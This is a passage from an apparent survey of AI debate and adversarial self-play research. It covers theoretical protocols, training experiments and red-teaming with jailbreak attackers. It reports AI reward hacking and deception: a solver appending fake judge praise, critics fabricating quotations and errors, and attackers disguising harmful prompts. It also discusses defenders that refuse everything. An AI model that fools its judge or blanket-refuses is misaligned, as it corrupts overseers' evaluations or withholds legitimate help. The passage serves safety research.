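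Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust the RSA argument because it looks so unlike an honest one. They saw no such sign in the physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. To do this, they chose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong, argued that it supported the answer, and repeated the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to prove anything. They concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough to search, or robust enough that they fail only if many steps are wrong.

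### Making the solver find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turned the robust case into a protocol. They first published it in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. The solver, here called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The critic, here called the estimator, does not have to pick out the false one. It only gives probabilities for the subclaims. The solver then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether the critic's probability p for it is too high (a = −1), too low (a = 1) or about right (a = 0). Its reward for the round is proportional to

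a × (v − p)

where v is the answer that the critic's own probabilities imply one level further down or, in the last round, the human judge's answer. The critic receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

Suppose the 100-step argument is again divided into ten groups of ten, with one false step that nobody can locate. The critic gives each group a 90% chance of being sound and each step a 99% chance. If the solver bets that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. The solver no longer benefits from obfuscation, because it now has to find fault with the critic's probabilities and can't do so without knowing where the error is.

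Basing rewards on the size of each error also avoids an incentive to exaggerate. When debaters simply win or lose, they can gain by overstating their confidence, as forecasters can in a contest with a single prize. Barnes and Christiano point out that if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% in 98 debates out of 100.

A dishonest critic can use the same protection against a true argument. If a conclusion needs all 100 steps, the critic can doubt each by 1% and reject the conclusion outright, and an honest solver again finds only tiny errors to bet on. The protocol therefore promises success only for arguments that are ρ-stable. This means that if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, then

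chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ ε

The 100-step chain has a ρ of 100, but ρ is 4 for a claim that requires support from a majority of 90 papers and has support from 60. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so a critic that rejects the claim must give the supporting papers, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong. This gives an honest solver large errors to expose.

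If an argument has d levels of subclaims, an honest solver that knows the answers and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. Against any solver, some critic can hold the average reward to

P(solver is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the critic can shrink by computing more. The critic needs only moderately more computing than the solver when each claim has few subclaims, but the bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. Stability matters only for the first guarantee. A false argument still loses on average if it is unstable, but so does a true one, and mathematical proofs tend to be of this kind. The paper suggests having computers check those separately.

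The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the solver commits to a strategy and the critic then gives its best response. In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the solver is right with probability above 1 − 5ε if its knowledge and the stability condition each fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. With a ρ of 4, three levels and an ε of 0.01, the solver is right more than 95% of the time, but only if each assumption fails on at most one question in 25,600. The guarantee is also an average over questions and doesn't apply to any particular one.

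### Honesty as a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. The solver states which subclaims are true. The critic then either shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on them, and the solver loses at once, or picks one subclaim at random for the next round.

The critic gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights equals ρ, and the critic picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. For the 60 supporting papers, each weight is 1/15 and the sum is 4. If the solver's conclusion is false, the critic has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a paper the solver is wrong about. If the solver claims that 50 of 99 papers support it, one error would overturn the majority, so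 ρ is 50 and the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive.

Over d levels, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least

1/ρ^d

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, each debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching it, so 300 debates will catch it more than 99% of the time. Checking every branch, with 90 papers at each split, would take 729,000 judgements.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both sides: neither can do better by being dishonest, whatever the other does. An honest solver with a stable argument always wins. If the answer is false, an honest critic wins with near certainty over enough debates. This holds for each individual question, and the critic does not need to know which subclaims are false because it can pick subclaims to check at random.

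Li and colleagues also proved that no rules can do much better. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any procedure that errs with probability at most ε must consult human judgement at least

m ≥ (1 − 2ε) ρ^d

times. In the example, an error rate of 5% requires at least 58 consultations. The count includes judgements that the critic makes or predicts for itself, so it does not contradict the earlier protocol in which the human judge checks only one step, since there the critic had to examine everything. The proof treats human judgement as a black box, which people can question but not look inside, and assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the argument are different.

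A system may not need a rival if its argument holds up despite scattered errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful. In their alternative, a single system proves its answer to a judge who spot-checks the proof. If changing any 5% of the human judgements would leave the answer the same, the judge needs on the order of 20 checks, however long the computation is. But this version protects only against liars with limited computing power, and it requires the steps of the computation to be fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-system method works for every computation that relies on human judgement.

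### When the judge favours the false side

All these debate theorems treat the judge's answers to the small, final questions as the standard of truth. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge an argument partly by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested using several judges, choosing or training better ones, and finding out which questions people cannot judge reliably. A vote among judges corrects individual mistakes but not a prejudice that most of them share. The theorem on probabilistic judgements does not solve this problem, and the 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

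*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that a small bias in how easy the truth is to argue can determine whether debaters tell it. Two debaters each choose a true or a false answer, then present evidence for it. Each piece of evidence moves the judge's log-odds toward the answer it supports, by 1 if that answer is false and by 1 + λ if it is true. If λ is 0.1, truth is slightly easier to argue, and 22 rounds are enough to persuade a judge who initially gave the truth a 10% chance. In equilibrium, both debaters then give the true answer, even if both would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. If λ is −0.1, both instead give the false answer, even if both would slightly prefer the judge to be right.

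The debaters in this model never rebut each other, so the model leaves out the main way debate is supposed to correct a judge. It describes what happens when a critic cannot show the judge the flaw. A critic that can reduce the dispute to something the judge sees clearly, like 7 × 13, can overcome the judge's bias about the larger question, but not a bias about that last step. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict does not determine what else the transcript conveys to the judge.

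### Whether training gets there

Training may never reach an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents can sometimes prevent this, but is not guaranteed to. Self-play does keep the two debaters equally able, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

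The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good enough critic exists, but it constructs that critic by a procedure that needs the true answers. Developers cannot run this procedure, so they would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a critic. According to the paper, they could tell whether training had worked from the solver's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if the solver cannot produce sound, stable arguments. But a solver facing a weak critic can earn a high reward by lying, so this test is reliable only if the critic is strong.

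Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to be easier to train, because a player's best strategy no longer depends on what its opponent is currently doing. Their result does not ensure that every lie is penalized during training, however. An honest solver wins against any critic, but a lying solver also wins against a critic that has stopped checking, so until the critic resumes checking, the reward does not push the solver toward honesty.

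## Debate between two systems: what training produced

Researchers have now trained language models to debate, so there is experimental evidence as well as theory about what training produces. In the most detailed experiment, a critic kept the solver from fooling the judge, and the solver became more accurate. But the critic was also rewarded for persuading the judge, and it learned to do so with objections that were often exaggerated or false.

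### Debates about hidden stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes the first training run that made a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama3-8B, a small open model, read a short story and defended assigned answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge, an adapted version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more persuasive, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

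Averaged over the course of training, the judge was right 68% of the time after reading one side's case, 75% after reading both sides' cases when neither side had seen the other's, and 77% after a debate. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from having two cases to compare, and refutation seems to have contributed little. Training against an opponent did change how the models argued. The debaters' speeches came to contain 96% more quoted words, while the model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted less and repeated itself more.

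This judge needed the debaters because it could not read the story, and one debater in every pair had to defend a false answer. But a developer who wants a useful solver has to let it choose its own answer, and the judge may not know whether that answer is right even when it can read everything relevant.

### Training a solver and a critic together

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied that case at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model acts as the judge and its verdicts supply the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, both as a solver that wrote solutions and as a critic that read each solution and wrote a short critique. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. It could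 solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

For each solution, the judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Both could reason privately before writing anything the judge would see.

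The researchers kept the correct answers out of this training. They used them to measure the results and to train a comparison model, whose performance shows roughly how well any judge could have done.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is only two points, and the results come from three training runs without a critic, four with a critic and one on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

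The results after the peak matter more, because a developer with no answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training then. With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy fell after the peak while its reward kept rising, but with the critic, its accuracy stayed near the peak.

### How the solver fooled the judge

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

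MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The invented figures below, for 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, show why the researchers preferred this score to plain accuracy.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 90% | 0.73 |
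| Fooled by the solver | 74 of 75 | 24 of 25 | 75% | 0.08 |
| Fooled by the critic | 35 of 75 | 2 of 25 | 58% | 0.35 |

The second judge accepts almost every answer. It is still right 75% of the time because most of the answers are right, but its verdicts carry almost no information.

Without a critic, the real judge's MCC declined steadily. The solver learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also learned to add commentary approving its own work, written as if by the judge or an absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

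One of these problems concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 already or might receive it later in the afternoon. Below its solution, the solver added imaginary remarks from the judge and the critic, including "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted the answer.

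Tricks like this spread easily because they work on any problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the solver was quicker to learn how to fool the judge, and its accuracy on new problems got worse.

With a critic present, the judge's MCC stayed steady for much longer. The solver still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks. The judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and assumed that the expression could reach a lower bound. The critic explained in under 100 words that no suitable numbers would make it do so, and the judge checked the point and rejected the answer.

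Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. To check, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the solver at about 40%. The researchers found no clear cycle, but they compared only nearby stages and could have missed a slow one.

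Debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because half of each batch trained the critic. Two alternatives that needed less compute, making the solver number its steps and having the judge choose between two solutions, both did worse than the judge alone.

### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, although under its instructions it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, and misleading the judge counted as a failure of its role. The critic behaved the same way under a second version of the instructions, which was to make the strongest case against the solution, so the reward had overridden the prompt.

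Many of the trained critic's objections were sound, for example when the solver had skipped a step or left a claim unjustified. Others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the eight verdicts but sometimes won one or two. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe cruder methods, including bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

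The favourable results depended on a cap on the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers, and the solver's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers believe that without such restrictions, fooling the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models. A cap can also exclude a valid objection that takes more than 150 words to explain.

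The critic was better at assessing solutions than at getting its assessments across to the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have responded too little or too erratically to the critic's arguments for the critic to learn from them.

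Asking the judge to rule on the final answer may have made this harder, because a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number. Even after a critic exposes a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to decide whether the answer is right. The debate theorems avoid this difficulty by reducing the dispute to a step the judge can check directly.

### Weaker judges, a reply and instructions to mislead

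To make the judge more dependent on the debaters, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The solver then fooled the judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped more. With a reply, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge without a reply. Under the normal judge, the reply made no difference.

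The weakened judge also allowed the critic to behave much worse. The critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and these tactics easily swayed the judge when there was no reply. When the solver could reply, it used bold type, capitals and accusations of its own, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics, perhaps because a false quotation is easy to expose once someone points to the original.

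In another test, the researchers told the solver to hide a mistake in its work and give a wrong final answer. It did so at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training, it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a mistake. With the weakened judge and no critic, the solver again learned to ignore the instruction, but then fooled the judge.

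Telling the critic to mislead the judge had a more lasting effect. Under the weakened judge, this critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept accepting them. The judge's verdicts became worse, but the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues call these mild tests, since a model that had acquired deceptive aims in earlier training might be harder to correct than one given a bad prompt.

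### Rising accuracy under a failing judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of another team, which ran a similar experiment at about the same time. That team trained Qwen3-30B models on easier mathematics problems, mainly with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training. With the weaker judge, its final accuracy was between the results of training with no critic and training on correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

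In this version, the critic spoke twice. It learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and denounce it in its second, when the solver could no longer reply. The same pattern developed more slowly with a stronger judge. These curves come from a single random seed, and the model could already solve most of the problems before the team restricted the length of its reasoning. They are better evidence of what a critic can learn than of how much debate improves a solver.

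The team blamed two features of the rules. One is the critic's one-sided reward. Suppose a solution is correct and all eight verdicts would accept it. The critic receives nothing if it concedes, but 0.125 if it invents a flaw that changes one verdict. If the invented flaw changes no verdicts, the critic loses nothing. It also cannot lose credibility, because the judge has no memory of earlier debates.

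The other feature is that the critic speaks last, so a false objection can go unanswered. Letting the solver reply helped under Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, which suggests that this matters. But their critic kept bluffing even when the solver could reply, so changing the order of speeches does not remove the incentive to bluff. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the critic gains simply from moving second, because it can tailor its attack to a solution it has read, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack.

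It may seem odd that a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. But the solver's incentive to be right depends only on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones:

incentive = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

In the earlier table, the judge fooled by the solver accepts 98.7% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones, a difference of 2.7 points. The judge fooled by the critic accepts 46.7% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones, a difference of 38.7 points. This second judge is less accurate, but it gives the solver about 14 times as much incentive to be right. If the critic's bluffs make every solution equally less likely to win, they are a common shock and do not change which solution earns most. The incentive disappears only when the judge rejects right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, which must happen when the critic wins almost every debate.

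### Whether the critic needs training

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They then selected the solutions that the judge scored highest. To imitate a trained critic, they gave more weight to the critiques that lowered each solution's score most. In the limit, this selects the solution a that maximises

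min over critiques c of J(a, c)

where J is the judge's score. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters, a weaker open model as the judge, and 28 questions involving programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score and lowered accuracy, as training did at DeepMind. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. On the formal proofs, a critique raised accuracy but a reply lowered it. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference to accuracy. These results suggest that the solver needs a critic, though perhaps not a trained one.

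In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, training a solver against a frozen critic did no better than training it with no critic. This may be because sampling chooses among solutions a model already produces, while a model trained with reinforcement learning can develop a trick over thousands of steps and apply it to every question. A frozen critic may handle the model's usual mistakes well but miss a new way of fooling the judge. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its solvers faced too little pressure for a stronger critic to matter, and its sample was too small to detect a modest benefit.

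One of the study's examples shows that a critique can lead the judge to the right verdict through a false calculation. A program was supposed to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching figure. For a figure with two branches of length one, the program's answer was 6. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weaker critique that supported this answer, and a zero chance after a stronger critique that gave the answer as 4. The program was wrong, but so was the stronger critique, because the correct answer is 5.

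### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when an untrained critic improves a judge's verdicts. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. They compared judges that heard both a solver and a critic, which was free to agree with the solver, with judges that heard only the solver defend its answer. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. The last two columns below show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

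| Debaters and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Checking without a critic | Checking with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

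The last two differences are not statistically significant, and a simpler prompt halved the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critique. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. The critic's advantage corresponds to the chance that it finds a flaw, and the judge's checking to the chance that the judge recognises the flaw. Together, these chances determine how often a lie succeeds. Because the advantage and the checking were either both present or both absent in every pair, the experiment cannot show how much each matters.

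Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the successful pairs, it accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer, while its rejections of right answers hardly changed. When the critics erred, they mostly endorsed a wrong answer and seldom invented a fault. DeepMind's critic also conceded often at first, until its one-sided reward trained it not to. A developer who tests a critic before training may therefore expect it to behave better after training than it will.

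In these debates, the judge reached the same verdict with or without further speeches at least 94% of the time. This is consistent with replies being valuable under DeepMind's weakened judge, because a reply matters most when the critique may be a bluff.

### Does a dishonest critic matter?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that developers can largely ignore the critic's conduct, because they will use only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney" whose job is to attack the solution as hard as possible, whether or not it is right. On their view, the protocol can work correctly even if the critic lies, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

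The team that trained the Qwen models accepts that a dishonest critic might be tolerable if only the solution matters, but it regards the one-sided reward and giving one side the last word as flaws in the protocol. It suggests penalising the critic when the solver exposes a false objection, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. It does not know whether these changes would be enough, or whether the critic would find a new trick after each one.

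The two positions differ less than they seem to. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also say that the critic's behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence", and they worry that capping critiques may suppress valid ones. The evidence so far supports tolerating the critic's bad behaviour within limits. In DeepMind's capped debates, the solver stayed accurate even though the critic quibbled and exaggerated, and under the weakened judge it coped even with a critic that fabricated errors. The same reward ruined the solver when there was no cap.

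The most informative measurement would be how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, tracked over a long run as the developer gradually relaxes the cap. If the gap between the two rates persists, the bluffing is mostly noise. If it shrinks, the solver is losing its incentive to be right, even if its accuracy has not yet fallen. A developer could also train one solver against a critic with the present reward and another against a critic rewarded when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Comparing them would show how much harm dishonesty does, but only on problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues trained the second kind of critic only against a frozen solver.

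Tests on mathematics may understate the harm a dishonest critic does, because a judge can check many objections by calculation. If the task is to assess a research plan, the judge may be unable to tell a false objection from a sound one, and the solver might learn to write plans that are hard to attack instead of good ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose studying such tasks by using a stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key.

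The critic's honesty would matter directly if developers also ran debates after training to catch bad behaviour, a possibility Brown-Cohen and Kenton mention. Developers would then rely on the judge's verdict itself, and a judge that rejects most correct work would be of little use.

Training the critic could affect the deployed model even if developers discard everything the critic writes, because the solver and the critic are the same network. That network has spent half its training learning to win arguments, sometimes by bluffing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton use debate mainly because rewarding a model for subverting its tests might teach it more generally that the ends justify the means. Rewarding it for deceiving a judge might teach it the same thing. The accuracy figures can't show whether it does, because they count only correct final answers. Training the critic as a separate network would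 double the memory required, but it would let researchers compare that solver's honesty with the shared network's on tasks unrelated to mathematics.

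## Attackers and defenders trained against each other

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. With language models, the usual attack is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a response that the model ought to refuse. Developers have mostly worked in rounds, collecting attacks that succeed, training the model to resist them, and then starting again. Several groups now train an attacker and a defender at the same time. One model writes a prompt, the other answers it, and a reward model scores the exchange. The attacker's job is to lower its rival's score, which would count as sabotage among workers.

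### Payoffs in Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites the requests it receives, trying to make harmful ones look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. Both sides reason privately before writing anything the other can see.

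The judge decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether it is a refusal. The defender gains one amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for doing the reverse. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's total. If the first amount is 2 and the second is 1, the payoffs are as follows.

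| Prompt | Response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 3 | −3 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −3 | 3 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 3 | −3 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | 1 |

### The refusal argument

Liu and colleagues proved that in equilibrium the defender never gives a harmful response. Their proof uses a simpler scale, on which a harmful response scores −1, a refusal 0, and every other safe response at least 0. V is the defender's average score in equilibrium.

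Suppose some prompt would still draw a harmful response. The attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well for the attacker, so V is at most −1. But the defender could refuse everything and score 0, so V is at least 0. These bounds contradict each other, so no such prompt exists.

A response counts as harmful here only if the judge scores it as harmful. If the judge mistakenly passes a harmful response, the attacker loses the point and, unlike a critic in a debate, cannot argue with the judge. Training then steers the attacker away from prompts that produce harmful responses the judge misses.

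The proof also holds only if a refusal scores at least zero on every prompt. The payoffs in the table meet this condition because harm counts for more than mistaken refusal. If harm counted for 1 and mistaken refusal for 2, refusing a harmless prompt would score −1 and a harmful response to it would score 1. The guarantee is therefore lost if the designer penalizes mistaken refusals too heavily.

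Self-RedTeam adds rewards outside the zero-sum game, for correct formatting and for rewriting a prompt without changing its intent. Liu and colleagues argue that these act as limits on the strategies each side may use, so the proof still applies. But one limit they list is that the defender must not refuse harmless prompts, and the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything. The proof would need to rely on a different defender, such as one that refuses harmful prompts and answers the rest safely.

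The proof also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. The proof requires an attacker that would switch to any prompt with a lower score, but a real attacker finds only some of those prompts. During training, the defender's rate of harmless responses settled near 100%. But when the researchers tested the five trained models on disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection, between 21% and 54% of the prompts still succeeded.

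### Prompts that nobody sends

Liu and colleagues assume in their proof that the defender always gives the same response to a given prompt. But language models choose their responses partly at random, and in that case an ordinary equilibrium guarantees only that the average score for each prompt is not negative.

Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which the best response is a refusal, so the defender scores 0. The defender would answer a second prompt usefully four times in five, scoring 0.5, and harmfully one time in five, scoring −1. Its average score on that prompt would be 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to send it. The defender has no reason to improve its response either, because it never receives the prompt. The two are therefore in equilibrium, even though the defender would sometimes respond harmfully to the second prompt.

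In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) rule this out by using a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If the defender always has a safe fallback that scores at least 0, its best response can't score below 0, so every response it might give is safe.

This guarantee does not depend on the attacker's reward, so the game need not be zero-sum. But it assumes that the defender already responds correctly to every prompt, and in practice the attacker's role is to find prompts the defender still gets wrong. MAGIC approximates the equilibrium by freezing the attacker while the defender trains, then freezing the defender while the attacker trains. The defender learns only from the prompts it receives, so training does not enforce the stricter condition on prompts it doesn't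 receive.

### Harmless prompts and blanket refusal

The proof works because the defender can fall back on refusing every request, but training could settle on that bad strategy. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a game scored only on safety, a defender that refuses every request does as well as possible in the worst case. An equilibrium of such a game therefore doesn't show whether the defender is useful.

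A defender that always refuses scores lower when some prompts are harmless. Under the payoffs in the table, if every prompt is harmful, it scores 3 each time, the same as a defender that can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If half the prompts are harmless, the defender that always refuses averages 2, while the other still scores 3. Half of Self-RedTeam's 26,000 starting prompts are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender sees the rest unchanged. Without the reward for preserving intent, the attacker could turn its harmless prompts into harmful ones, leaving the defender with no disguised harmless prompts to answer.

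The harmless prompts seem to work best when some of them look like attacks. Wen and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Training | Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded | Disguised harmless prompts answered | Plain harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
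| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

When trained without an attacker, the model resisted most disguised harmful prompts but also refused half of the disguised harmless ones, apparently because it took the disguise itself as a sign of harm. When trained in the full game, it was somewhat less safe on this test but refused far fewer legitimate requests.

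Some prompts are harmless in one conversation but complete a harmful task in another. La Malfa and colleagues proved that a defender that sees only the current prompt must either refuse such a prompt in both conversations or risk doing harm in one. Remembering a fixed number of recent prompts does not solve the problem in general, because the relevant information may have come earlier. The defender needs a running record of any information that matters for safety. La Malfa and colleagues also propose changing the objective so that the designer first requires zero failures, then chooses from the defenders that qualify the one that is most helpful in its worst case.

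### More varied attacks and fewer successes

Liu and colleagues trained five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 14 safety benchmarks, three of which use attackers that adapt to the model. Someone had removed the safety training from one of the models. For the other four, measures of how well a model handles harmful requests improved by 33% to 45% on average.

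The paper reports a fall in attack success of up to 95%, which matches a test of undisguised requests where Llama's rate of harmful responses fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Disguised prompts were harder to stop. On WildJailbreak, the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86% to 49%, and the adaptive attackers' success rate fell by an average of 31% across models. The models answered nearly as many disguised harmless prompts as before, except the one without safety training, which went from answering 99% to 81%.

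Training the two sides together also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender can keep using a tactic that works, and 86% of its prompts came to rely on a single one. A defender that is also learning will eventually block that tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning. A 14-billion-parameter defender trained this way was about 17% more robust than one trained on a fixed set of attacks.

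However, a learning opponent does not always keep attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders at Microsoft using GRPO, and the attackers still converged on a few ways of framing a request. Methods that preserve randomness in word choice did little to help, because an attacker can word the same strategy in many ways. The researchers suspect that this narrowness explains why their defenders remained vulnerable to one older family of jailbreaks.

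OpenAI had the same problem and addressed it by adding defenders. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced many defenders with different weaknesses, it had to examine each one. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

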